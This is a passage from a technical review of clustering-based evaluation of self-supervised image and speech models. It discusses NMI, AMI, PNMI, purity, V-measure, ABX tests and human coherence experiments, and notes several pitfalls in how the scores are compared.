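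The high scores of the networks trained with labels are less informative than they look, because those networks learned to separate the same 1,000 ImageNet classes that the probe receives as input. DINO's jump from 68.7 with ResNet-50 to 81.5 with ViT-Base is more interesting, because neither network used labels and linear accuracy rose by only 3 points. Laina and colleagues conclude that the transformer's space is more interpretable. Its vectors are also shorter, with 768 entries instead of 2,048, which may make K-means clustering easier.

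### The number of clusters

Laina and colleagues repeated the comparison with six values of K from 500 to 3,000. The estimated MI rose with K, as the theory of MI predicts, but the ranking stayed mostly the same from K = 1,000 upwards. The exceptions were BYOL, another model trained without labels, which caught up with the leaders at high K, and PCL-v2, which fell behind.

The levels of the scores are much less stable than the ranking, as the results for SeLa-v1 show:

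| SeLa-v1 | K = 1,000 | K = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NMI | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| AMI | 49.0 | 37.4 |
| NMI of random clusters | 22 | 45 |

The last row comes from Vinh and colleagues' exact formula for the score expected by chance, assuming equal clusters and about 256,000 test photographs. Working backwards from the published NMI and AMI gives almost the same values, 21 and 44. AMI requires a table of counts, so the published scores evidently compare each photograph's predicted cluster with its actual one instead of using the loss directly. With 3,000 clusters, chance would produce most of the NMI of 64.7. NMIs from different values of K should therefore not be compared.

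*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted, 2026) tested newer models on camera-trap photographs of 30 mammal and 30 bird species. The two groups were clustered separately, so the true K was 30 for each. The study compared the clusters directly with the species, without a probe. Its main score was the V-measure, which equals NMI with the arithmetic mean. For DINOv3, the score was highest at K = 30 (0.909) and fell to 0.880 at K = 45. For CLIP and two other models that learned from images with text, it was 1–3% higher at 45 than at 30. The best K therefore depends on the model, and a comparison at a single K may favour one model over another.

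The extra clusters may still be meaningful despite the drop above 30. When Markoff and colleagues deliberately made more clusters than species, some clusters separated males from females, young animals from adults, or different coats. An ecologist might value those distinctions, but the V-measure counts them as errors because the labels cover only species.

### The clustering method

Some models assign photographs to clusters themselves, which makes it possible to compare their clusters with those of K-means on the same network. Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020), in *SCAN*, first train a network without labels and then train the cluster assignments in a separate step, to keep the clusters from depending on low-level features such as colour. Laina and colleagues got an NMI of 73.8 for SCAN's own 1,000 clusters and 69.0 for K-means clusters of its vectors. This difference is larger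 than the gap between OBoW and DINO. (They also give the AMI of SCAN's own clusters as 73.8, which is probably a copying error, since the chance level in the K-means row implies about 67.)

For SeLa-v1 the effect was reversed. Its own 3,000 clusters had an NMI of 62.0, while K-means clusters had 64.7. SeLa forces its clusters to be nearly equal in size, which Laina and colleagues think weakens them. K-means can thus understate or improve on the grouping a model has learned.

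*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compared six clustering procedures on 26 image datasets, using networks trained only on ImageNet. The AMI scores of any two procedures had a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99, but the calculation pools easy and hard datasets and includes untrained networks and raw pixels. Any reasonable procedure will score higher on photographs of common objects than on photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, and this alone produces a high correlation. Two procedures could still rank two good models differently on a given dataset.

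Markoff and colleagues tested the steps around the model more thoroughly, with thousands of combinations:

| What varies | V-measure |
|---|---|
| Model | DINOv3 0.82, DINOv2 0.77, three others 0.60–0.65 |
| Compression to two dimensions | t-SNE 0.74, UMAP 0.73, Isomap 0.48, PCA 0.37, kernel PCA 0.35 |
| Clustering algorithm (birds, DINOv3 with t-SNE) | Hierarchical with K = 30 0.96, HDBSCAN 0.95, DBSCAN 0.67 |

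t-SNE and UMAP, two nonlinear methods that try to keep neighbours together, scored far above the other three, and this gap was larger than the spread between the models. Being nonlinear was not enough in itself, since kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of principal component analysis (PCA), scored slightly below the ordinary linear one. DBSCAN did badly because it produced about 250 clusters for 30 species and rejected more than a quarter of the photographs as outliers.

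The ranking of the two DINO models was nevertheless quite robust. DINOv3 was significantly ahead in 34 of 60 combinations of methods and DINOv2 in only two. However, Markoff and colleagues point out that t-SNE expands dense clusters and distorts the distances between separate ones, so clusters found in its coordinates partly reflect the projection. Their best result without a known K, a V-measure of 0.943 for DINOv3 with t-SNE and HDBSCAN, therefore depends on the whole procedure and not just DINOv3's latent space.

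In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) applied a method similar to the reverse probe's first steps to video. A small add-on replaced each vector from V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, with the symbol for the nearest of eight learned centres. In three comparisons, the MI between symbols and categories of human action was only 0.036–0.117 bits, although it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Liu divides by 3 bits, the most that eight symbols can carry, and gets 1.2–3.9%. If each comparison involves two equally common categories, the MI can be at most 1 bit, and the same values are 4–12% of that maximum. The MI may also be low because eight symbols are too few to separate the actions.

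### Do clusters favour models trained by clustering?

Several of the models form clusters during training. PCL-v2 combines clustering with contrastive learning, which brings views of the same photograph together and pushes different photographs apart. MoCo-v2 uses contrastive learning alone. With the same amount of training, the two have almost the same linear accuracy, 67.6 and 67.7, but PCL-v2's NMI is 4.1 points higher. That gap could arise because K-means suits a space shaped by clustering, whether or not the resulting clusters are more meaningful.

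Laina and colleagues reply that the highest-ranked models are MoCo-v3, which is contrastive, and OBoW, which predicts visual words. They add that SeLa and DeepCluster-v2 use clustering algorithms other than plain K-means and train with 3,000 clusters instead of 1,000. If these models owed their scores to a match with the test, one would expect the ranking to depend on K.

The reply is only partly convincing. Elsewhere in the same paper, Laina and colleagues list OBoW among the methods that use a clustering mechanism, so it is a weak counterexample. MoCo-v3 is a better one, and so is SwAV, which clusters during training but scores about the same as DINO. Clustering in training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, but it may still help. If part of PCL-v2's advantage came from the geometry, we would expect its relative decline at higher K. Settling the question would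 require showing people clusters from PCL-v2 and MoCo-v2 and comparing how well they understand them.

### Other photographs

To check whether the scores carry over to other images, Laina and colleagues took four of the models trained on ImageNet, clustered their vectors for Places-365, a collection of scenes, and trained new probes. With K = 1,000, NMI was 54.8 for MoCo-v2, 56.7 for SeLa-v2, 58.0 for SwAV and 58.3 for DeepCluster-v2. The order was the same as on ImageNet, except that SwAV and SeLa-v2 had swapped places.

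ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, was a harder test. This time the probes and cluster centres from ImageNet were kept unchanged. The probes used only the expert concepts because some ObjectNet categories do not exist in ImageNet.

| Model | NMI on ImageNet | NMI on ObjectNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 60.1 | 26.7 | 12.7 |
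| SwAV | 62.8 | 26.4 | 17.7 |
| SeLa-v2 | 62.9 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 63.3 | 26.8 | 19.7 |
| OBoW | 64.8 | 27.5 | 12.2 |

Laina and colleagues write that the ranking stays roughly the same except for OBoW. This is true of accuracy, where OBoW drops to last place. By NMI, OBoW is still first and SeLa-v2 is last, but the models are now so close that the order means little. The cause of the general drop is unclear. The vectors may fall in unexpected clusters, but the expert classifiers may also make more mistakes on unusual photographs.

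Networks can rank differently on images unlike their training data. Lowe and colleagues compared networks trained with and without labels on the same ImageNet photographs. On datasets similar to ImageNet, the networks trained without labels had an AMI 9.8 points lower on average than those trained with labels. On distant datasets, such as satellite images, textures and microscope slides, their AMI was 4.1 points higher on average. (Both averages leave out MAE, a model that needs further training before it classifies whole images well.) Further training with ImageNet labels raised the AMI of the networks first trained without labels by 11.1 points on the similar datasets and lowered it by 5.8 points on the distant ones. The advantage of supervised networks on ImageNet therefore does not show that they organise images in general more meaningfully.

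### Other labels

Laina and colleagues measured what each group of expert concepts adds to the ImageNet labels:

| Concepts | MoCo-v1 | OBoW | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels only (NMI) | 47.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| With objects | +2.7 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| With scenes | +2.9 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| With materials | +2.9 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| With textures and colours | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| With text, sentiment and style | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

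All groups together raised MoCo-v1's NMI to 55.9 and OBoW's to 71.5. A score based only on ImageNet labels would have missed some structure that people have words for. The negative values presumably come from imperfect training, since an ideal probe could ignore useless concepts. They suggest that differences of a few tenths of a point are not worth interpreting.

Laina and colleagues concluded from the small gains for MoCo-v3 that its representation shares very little information with concepts outside ImageNet's labels. But the table measures only what a group of concepts adds once the ImageNet labels are known. Even if a cluster of fishing boats at sea encodes "water", the concept adds nothing when the label "fishing boat" already predicts the cluster.

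The probes trained for the ObjectNet test make this clearer because they didn't use the ImageNet labels. OBoW's NMI on ImageNet was 64.8 with expert concepts only and 64.7 with ImageNet labels only. For the other four models in both comparisons, the two scores differed by at most 3 points, and the five models ranked in the same order with either label set.

The absolute score is harder to interpret. Laina and colleagues also trained a probe to predict ImageNet's own 1,000 classes from the expert concepts. It classified 46.8% of photographs correctly, with an NMI of 64.2. These scores were limited partly because the expert concepts lack many fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog. The researchers take the result as evidence that the expert concepts complement ImageNet's labels. People defined the ImageNet classes, so they are about as interpretable as a grouping can be, but they score slightly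 lower than OBoW's clusters with the same concepts. If the concept list included the ImageNet labels, the same classes would score 100. An NMI of 65 may therefore mean that the clusters are obscure or that the concept list has no names for them.

When each image has several labels, researchers can check which one a model's clusters match best. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. In Lowe and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, clusters from the network trained with labels had an AMI of 34 with the object and 19 with the art form, while DINO's had 18 and 24. DINO ranked last among the ResNet-50 models on objects and first on art forms. For photographs of house numbers, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font more than the digit in the centre, which is the official label.

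A more practical example is BreakHis, a collection of microscope images of breast tumours. DINO's clusters had an AMI of 22 with the type of tumour, 35 with the magnification and 35 with the slide. A pathologist would recognise all three properties but would want to sort by the first. In photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, clusters contained much of the information about broad groups such as kingdom and class, but at most 10% of the information about species. (This AMI uses the asymmetric normalisation, by the labels alone.)

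Because the choice of labels matters so much, a score that doesn't need them would be useful. Lowe and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score when labels are missing, since they found a strong rank correlation between it and AMI across datasets and networks, especially after compression with UMAP. The results for cells are a reason for caution, as are those for the house-number dataset, where silhouette scores were about as high as on the other datasets even though AMI was very low.

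### Reading the clusters

Laina and colleagues also looked at the photographs to check whether the clusters made sense. They searched for pairs of clusters that the probe often confused when it had only the ImageNet labels, but confused much less often after they added a group of concepts. The probe's weights indicated which concepts separated the clusters. In one pair, both clusters showed French horns, and the concept "person" separated people playing the instrument from the instrument alone. Scene concepts separated flying birds from perched ones, and textures separated cut fruit from whole fruit.

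These examples are easy to understand, and the ImageNet labels would have missed the distinctions. But Laina and colleagues chose them for the large drop in confusion, so they are weak evidence about a typical cluster. The readers also had the list of concepts in front of them, which makes a pattern easier to find. The 2022 paper has no experiment in which people sort new photographs into clusters without such help, although Laina and colleagues tested people this way on image clusters in 2020.

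The close relation between reverse probing and linear accuracy may not appear in tests with people on newer models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports such tests for DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, using single features instead of clusters, and finds no correlation between human interpretability and performance on any benchmark examined.

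## Labelled speech: how well sound clusters match phonemes

A cluster of photographs can score badly just because the concept list has no name for it. This is less of a problem with speech, because linguists have already divided many languages into phonemes, the consonants and vowels that tell words apart. English has about 40. The labels also cover the whole recording, because a speech recogniser can use a transcript to find when each phoneme starts and ends, which is called forced alignment. Speech models typically compute one vector every 20 milliseconds, so an hour of speech provides 180,000 labelled vectors.

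The labels are still imperfect. Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) note in *DiscoPhon*, a benchmark of 12 languages, that even linguists find it hard to say how many phonemes a language has. The benchmark's automatic alignments reflect standard pronunciations and may leave out important distinctions, such as Mandarin tones.

### Phone purity, cluster purity and PNMI

HuBERT is a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. K-means first clusters the audio frames by their MFCCs, 39 numbers that traditionally summarize the sound spectrum. A network then learns to predict the clusters of masked frames from the surrounding sound. In a second round, K-means clusters this network's vectors, and a new network learns to predict the new clusters. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, measured how well such clusters match phonemes, using three scores that later speech papers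 have adopted.

Suppose 100 frames contain a vowel and two similar consonants:

| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "s" | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| "z" | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Phone purity is majority purity with phonemes as labels. Here 50 + 20 + 20 frames have their cluster's most common phoneme, so it is 0.90. Cluster purity is the share of frames that lie in the main cluster of their phoneme, which is also 0.90 here. Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears once the cluster is known:

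PNMI = I(phoneme; cluster) / H(phoneme).

The phonemes have an entropy of 1.5 bits, of which 0.36 bits remain once the cluster is known, so PNMI is 0.76. Cluster purity and PNMI have both already appeared under the name "homogeneity", which means cluster purity in HOLE and PNMI in scikit-learn.

Changing the number of clusters moves the scores in different directions:

| Clustering | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI |
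|---|---|---|---|
| All frames in one cluster | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The three clusters above | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Cluster A divided evenly between two speakers | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| B and C also divided by phoneme | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| One cluster per frame | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Splitting a cluster never lowers MI, and therefore never lowers PNMI. It never lowers phone purity either, while cluster purity can only stay the same or fall. K-means scores follow this pattern as K grows, though not strictly. A phoneme may therefore be scattered over dozens of clusters even when PNMI is high, and clusters may mix many phonemes even when cluster purity is high.

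Chance explains little of the rise in PNMI. The rule of thumb for chance mutual information gives about 0.05 nats for 500 random clusters and 40 phonemes in an hour of speech, while the phoneme entropy can be as high as 3.7 nats.

Other normalisations do penalise extra clusters. *Voice Conversion Based Speaker Normalization for Acoustic Unit Discovery* (2021) divides by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, partly to make results with different numbers of clusters easier to compare. *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation* (2026) uses the geometric mean. *An Empirical Evaluation of Zero Resource Acoustic Unit Discovery* (2017), however, uses the name NMI for the PNMI formula.

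### HuBERT by round, layer and K

Hsu and colleagues repeated K-means ten times for each setting. With clusters fitted on 100 hours of English audiobooks, the average PNMI was:

| Vectors | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| HuBERT, first round, layer 6 | 0.575 | 0.686 |

PNMI varied little across the ten runs, and fitting K-means on one hour of speech instead of 100 lowered it by about 0.01. Training the network affected PNMI far more than raising K did. But raising K on HuBERT's vectors still increased PNMI by 0.11, which is larger than many of the gaps between recent speech models.

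For the MFCCs, Hsu and colleagues report that phone purity increased from 0.335 to 0.356 as K rose from 100 to 500, while cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031.

The best layer depended on the training round. In the first round, the scores peaked around the sixth of 12 layers and dropped sharply in the last few, possibly because those layers had learned to reproduce the poor MFCC clusters. In the second round, the scores generally improved with depth. The best layer of the second round had a higher phone purity and PNMI than the best of the first, but a slightly lower cluster purity. So even with K fixed, the ranking of two models can depend on which score is used.

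Cluster purity also needs a baseline. *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) compares the standard HuBERT with a version trained further to recognise phonemes, using 500 clusters for each. PNMI rose from 0.669 to 0.846 and phone purity from 0.685 to 0.858, but cluster purity rose only from 0.093 to 0.131. If 40 phonemes shared 500 clusters equally and no cluster mixed two phonemes, cluster purity would still be about 0.08, because each phoneme would be spread over 12 or 13 clusters.

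The evidence is clearer when both purities rise at the same K. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) kept the cluster centres the same but also took account of how speech divides into longer segments when assigning frames to clusters. This improved both purities in every configuration, so some of the fragmentation came from assigning each frame separately rather than from the vectors.

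### What the extra clusters contain

Some of the extra clusters capture details smaller than a phoneme. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) treats each phoneme as a distribution over clusters. On average, vowels were spread over more clusters than consonants, and similar sounds had similar distributions. The broadest division was between obstruents, such as "t" and "s", and sonorants, such as "m" and the vowels. The paper concludes that the clusters represent "sub-phonemic events". A phonetician would recognise this structure, but it lowers cluster purity. *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026) interprets low cluster purity at large K as finer detail rather than a fault.

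Other clusters depend on the voice or on neighbouring sounds. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) scored the same clusters against phonemes, speakers and genders with the V-measure, which does penalise extra clusters. The clusters matched phonemes much better than speakers or genders. As K grew, the phoneme score peaked and then fell, while the speaker and gender scores kept rising. The same phoneme also tended to get different clusters in different contexts. The 2023 information-theoretic study did not control for speaker or context, so these may explain some of the spread it found for vowels.

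All such detail counts as noise when clusters are scored against phoneme labels, although some of it matters to listeners. In the 2024 phoneme-classification study, the version with the higher PNMI gave poorer results when the clusters were turned back into sound. A model that kept only phonemes would have a perfect PNMI but lose the difference between a cheerful and a weary "yes".

### ABX tests

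ABX tests do not require clusters, so there is no K to choose. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, describe a typical one. A and X are recordings of the same sound sequence, such as "bag", and B is a recording of one that differs in a single phoneme, such as "beg". The test succeeds if X lies closer to A than to B in the latent space. The score is the average over all such triples,

D = average of (1 if d(A, X) < d(B, X), ½ if they are equal, otherwise 0),

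where d is the distance. Papers usually report the error rate, 1 − D, which is 50% for guessing. Because recordings differ in length, an algorithm first finds the best alignment between their frames.

The researcher also chooses what stays constant. All three recordings may come from one speaker, or A and B may come from one speaker and X from another, which is harder if the vectors also encode the voice. The researcher can also reverse the test to see whether the vectors distinguish speakers when the phonemes are the same. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux did this for HuBERT and found that further training designed to remove speaker differences raised the error in telling speakers apart, as intended.

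ABX depends only on which of the two distances is smaller, so moving well-separated sounds further apart does not improve the score, though it would improve the silhouette. Stretching one axis can still change the result. In the earlier example of four photographs, let X be the bright dog, A the dark dog and B the bright cat. X is 1 from A and 4 from B, so the test succeeds. After the stretching, X is 10 from A and still 4 from B, so the test fails. ABX also needs labels, since someone has to decide which recordings contain the same sound.

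*Are words easier to learn from infant- than adult-directed speech?* (2017) reports that earlier work by Schatz found ABX more statistically stable than K-means and other standard algorithms. ABX also predicted those algorithms' results better than they predicted each other's. People can take the ABX test too, whereas PNMI has no direct human counterpart. In *Perceptimatic* (2020), participants heard the same triples as the models and chose whether A or B was more like X, which lets researchers compare a model's distances with human errors on individual recordings.

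ABX and PNMI can rank models in opposite order. On the six test languages of DiscoPhon, after further training on ten hours of each language, Poli and colleagues obtained these averages for two of their models:

| Model | ABX error | PNMI | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, trained on VoxPopuli | 5.5% | 57.6% | 98.0% |
| SpidR, trained on MMS-ulab | 6.4% | 64.6% | 65.4% |

SpidR is another model trained without labels, and VoxPopuli and MMS-ulab are multilingual collections of recordings. Phone error is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the number of phonemes in the correct transcript, after each cluster is replaced with its most common phoneme. ABX used the full vectors here, whereas PNMI and phone error used 256 clusters. HuBERT's vectors may therefore separate the sounds well, with some of that separation lost in K-means clustering.

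### Usefulness in later tasks

Large differences in PNMI do go with better speech recognition. Hsu and colleagues trained HuBERT on clusters of varying quality and measured the errors of the resulting recognisers:

| Clusters used for training | PNMI | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, K = 100 | 0.243 | 17.9% |
| MFCCs, K = 500 | 0.276 | 18.4% |
| HuBERT, first round, K = 500 | 0.637 | 11.9% |
| HuBERT, second round, K = 500 | 0.704 | 10.8% |

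The small gain from using more MFCC clusters did not reduce the errors. *Differentiable K-means for Fully-optimized Discrete Token-based ASR* (2025) similarly reports that combining several layers of a model improved PNMI more than recognition accuracy.

Spoken language models are a harder test. They learn to continue sequences of clusters, or codes, much as a text model continues sequences of words. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, compared SpidR with a successor, SpidR 2.0, after training both on the same English audiobooks:

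| | SpidR | SpidR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in use, out of 256 | 203 | 128 |
| PNMI, six test languages | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Phone error, same languages | 80.8% | 66.7% |
| ABX error, English | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Language model prefers real word to non-word | 73.9% | 76.7% |
| Language model prefers grammatical sentence | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| Word error after turning codes back into sound | 1.9% | 3.4% |

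SpidR 2.0 has the lower PNMI but is better at everything except reproducing the sound. Part of the drop in PNMI probably comes from using fewer codes. Each code also lasts 70–90 milliseconds instead of about 40, which is closer to the length of an average phoneme. PNMI compares individual frames, so avoiding needless switches between codes in the middle of a sound does not raise the score.

To find a better predictor, Higuchi and colleagues correlated six measures with language-model accuracy across five versions of the model and eight layers. Bitrate (the amount of information in the codes per second) and word MAP (which is high when recordings of the same word lie closer to each other than to other words) had the strongest correlations, and ABX had the weakest. Within SpidR 2.0, the ABX correlation changed sign, because earlier layers made more ABX errors but produced better language models.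 Older studies cited in *fastabx*, however, found that good ABX scores went with more coherent generated speech. Higuchi and colleagues recommend word MAP over both ABX and PNMI, but their evidence comes from closely related models, so the recommendation may not hold for other designs.

No single phoneme score could predict performance on every task, because a version of a system that does better on one task can do worse on another. *Kanade* (2026) presents a system that turns speech into 12.5 or 25 codes per second. The 25-per-second version had fewer word errors in speech recognition (7.1% against 8.1%), but its language model distinguished real words from non-words 69.7% of the time, against 76.6% for the slower version.

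The ranking of two models can also depend on how their vectors are read. Higuchi and colleagues compared SpidR 2.0 with DinoSR, an earlier model. DinoSR had the higher phone error on English, 45.0% against 35.0%, when each code stood for its most common phoneme. It had the lower error, 3.7% against 4.3%, when they trained a classifier on the vectors instead. The two tests used different data and procedures, but probes and clusterings can produce opposite rankings even on the same vectors.

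*LM-SPT* (2025) uses whole sentences instead of phonemes. It reduces each utterance's sequence of codes to a single symbol and measures the MI between symbols and sentences, using about 44,000 recordings of 400 sentences. This tests whether different speakers' versions of a sentence get similar codes, which PNMI does not test. But dividing the MI by the entropy of the sentences alone, as in PNMI, would give a score of 1 to a method that gave every recording its own symbol.

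### Languages and recordings

Poli and colleagues fix the number of clusters, K, at 256 in the main part of DiscoPhon because adding clusters can raise the scores. With SpidR trained on VoxPopuli and then on each language, phone error still ranged from 41% in Basque to 96% in Mandarin. Most errors were extra phonemes, which appear when the codes switch too often. The benchmark has 29 phoneme labels for Basque and 42 for Mandarin, which may explain part of the difference.

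A stricter test requires exactly one cluster for each phoneme and one for silence. On this test, all of the models had average phone error rates above 100%, which is possible because extra phonemes count as errors. Their clusters contain much information about phonemes but do not match a linguist's phoneme inventory.

The training recordings also affect the scores. When Higuchi and colleagues trained SpidR on 19 languages instead of English alone, its PNMI on the test languages rose from 56.2% to 58.1%, but its phone error also rose, from 80.8% to 88.6%.

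The choice of test sentences may also inflate a score. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examines Mimi, a system that describes each moment of speech with several codes at once. The first code had the highest PNMI, but the others reached about 0.55 to 0.67. These figures come from two sentences that every speaker in the TIMIT collection reads aloud. Many phonemes occur in only one or two contexts in them, so a code that captured the surrounding sounds could predict a phoneme without representing it in general.

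## Human tests of image clusters

People can take the ABX test on speech themselves, and a similar test exists for clusters of photographs. Researchers can use it to check whether people can learn to recognise the clusters that match human labels. Laina and colleagues ran this check in 2020, two years before publishing the automated reverse probe.

### Ten examples and a choice

The 2020 experiment used two models trained on ImageNet without labels. SeLa assigns every photograph to one of 3,000 clusters during training. MoCo-v1 forms no clusters, so Laina and colleagues grouped its vectors into 3,000 clusters with K-means. They used the 1,000 ImageNet labels to compute the entropy version of purity for each cluster, then selected ten clusters per model from each of seven purity bands.

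The participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed ten random photographs from a cluster and two new photographs, one from the cluster and one from outside it. The participant chose the one that fitted the ten better. The share of correct choices is the cluster's semantic coherence, C. If someone knows the answer in a share k of the tasks and guesses in the rest, C = k + (1 − k)/2, so a coherence of 75% means they knew the answer in only half the tasks.

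Every cluster had 20 tasks with three answers each, for a total of 600 answers per band. Across all conditions, 25,829 people answered 12,000 different tasks. Each person gave about 1.4 answers on average, so few could have learned a cluster through practice. The experiment also included 20 of ImageNet's own classes as a control, and people chose correctly on these 99.0% of the time, so the task is easy when the group is a familiar category.

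The test's difficulty depends on the photograph from outside the cluster, called the negative. A random negative can come from any other cluster and tests whether the original cluster has any recognisable theme. Hard negatives come from the cluster whose average vector is closest to the original's, so they test whether people can tell the two clusters apart.

### Purity and human accuracy

Purity is easier to interpret as a number of labels. A cluster spread evenly over n of the 1,000 labels has a purity of 1 − log n / log 1,000, so a purity of 0.5 corresponds to about 32 equally common labels. The table gives this number for each band, with semantic coherence in per cent:

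| Purity | Equally common labels | SeLa, random | MoCo, random | SeLa, hard | MoCo, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2–4 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
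| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

With random negatives, purity mainly separates the worst clusters from the rest. SeLa's coherence rises from 71.8% to 94.2% between the first two bands and then stays near the maximum. People recognised a cluster as mixed as one with 20 equally common labels almost as easily as a cluster with a single label.

A cluster can have low purity but still show a clear concept if the label set has no label for that concept. One SeLa cluster consists of babies, for which ImageNet has no label, and its most frequent label is "bassinet". Other clusters seem to share a material, such as felt, or a shape, such as a black circle. Dogs cause a different problem. ImageNet has labels for more than a hundred breeds, but both models tend to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity or pose. A cluster of sleeping dogs may therefore contain dozens of labels,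 even though it is easy to see what the photographs have in common.

However, participants can achieve high accuracy without finding a cluster's exact theme. If a cluster shows sleeping dogs, for example, a participant who notices only that it shows dogs can still reject most random negatives, because nearly nine in ten ImageNet photographs show no dog.

The results for the lowest purity band are harder to interpret. Laina and colleagues observed that clusters with very low purity often consist of blurry or grainy photographs. In this band, MoCo's coherence was 18 percentage points higher than SeLa's, and the published 95% confidence intervals are far apart (87.1–92.1% and 68.0–75.4%). But those intervals were calculated as if the 600 answers were independent, although they concern only ten clusters. If people recognised some clusters every time and could only guess at the others, SeLa's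 result would mean that they were guessing at five or six of the ten clusters, and MoCo's that they were guessing at two. A difference of three or four clusters could easily be due to chance.

### Neighbouring clusters

With hard negatives, accuracy was 55–75% in every band. For SeLa clusters with a purity of 0.8–0.9, it fell from 99.8% with random negatives to 63.8% with hard ones, about what people would score if they knew the answer in 28% of tasks and guessed in the rest. The three people who answered each task also agreed less, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level) falling from 0.998 to 0.22.

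Laina and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of clusters, which is three times the number of ImageNet labels. A model that has to fill 3,000 clusters will probably split some concepts across several of them, so a cluster and its nearest neighbour show much the same thing. Purity does not measure this splitting, because each fragment of a class is as pure as the whole, so high purity is no evidence that a cluster's boundaries match those a person would choose.

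Some divisions within a label make sense to people. SeLa has separate clusters for portraits of snow leopards and for views of the whole animal, and it separates indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, a distinction that ImageNet's labels lack. Purity is the same whether such a division is meaningful or arbitrary. Researchers could use hard negatives to tell the two cases apart if they looked at individual clusters instead of averages. But Laina and colleagues warn that hard negatives alone are a poor measure of coherence, because a cluster that anyone would understand gets a low score if it has a near-duplicate.

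The experiment has no hard-negative results for ImageNet's own classes, which would have been a useful comparison. Most people would probably struggle to tell apart two similar terrier breeds after seeing ten photographs of one of them, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from fragmented concepts and how much from real distinctions that take practice to see.

### Descriptions in place of examples

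A person may recognise a group without being able to say what unites it, so Laina and colleagues also measured describability. Participants saw the same pairs of photographs, but with a short description of the cluster instead of the ten examples. Each person could do only one such task per cluster per day, so that they would not learn the cluster from the photographs.

With descriptions written by people, accuracy was at least 94% for both models in every band above a purity of 0.4. In the lowest band, it was 84.2% for SeLa, 12 points higher than with examples. A phrase such as "low quality photo" can apparently convey a theme that people miss when they look at ten photographs of different things. In MoCo's lowest band, however, accuracy was lower with descriptions (78.3%) than with examples (89.8%). It was also slightly lower with ImageNet's class names (95.6%) than with examples (99.0%),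 perhaps because not everyone knows that an "admiral" can be a butterfly.

The automatic descriptions came from a program that works in three steps:

1. An existing captioning model writes a caption for every photograph in the cluster.
2. A language model turns each caption into a vector, so that captions with similar meanings lie close together.
3. The program picks the caption that is closest on average to the others in its cluster and furthest from those in other clusters.

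These captions were nearly as useful as human descriptions. Accuracy was 78.7% for SeLa and 83.7% for MoCo in the lowest band, and between 90.7% and 98.7% in the others. But the negatives were random, so a vague caption could be enough to choose correctly. SeLa's 3,000 clusters had only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters shared the caption "biological species perched on a branch", which would help someone rule out an unrelated image but not tell those 27 clusters apart.

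In a test without participants, Laina and colleagues entered the automatic captions into an image search engine and used SeLa to assign the results to clusters. Given one image found with a cluster's own caption and one found with another cluster's, SeLa matched the right image to the cluster 91% of the time. But when it had to choose among all 3,000 clusters, it assigned only 8% of the images correctly. For the clusters used in the human experiments, the figure was 13% with automatic captions and 18% with human descriptions, so even the human descriptions left out much of what defines a cluster for the model.

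Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, found that different people often described the same cluster differently. The study examined two algorithms that cluster the photographs on which an object detector makes mistakes. Fifteen participants looked at 20 photographs from a cluster at a time and described the kind of image on which they thought the detector failed.

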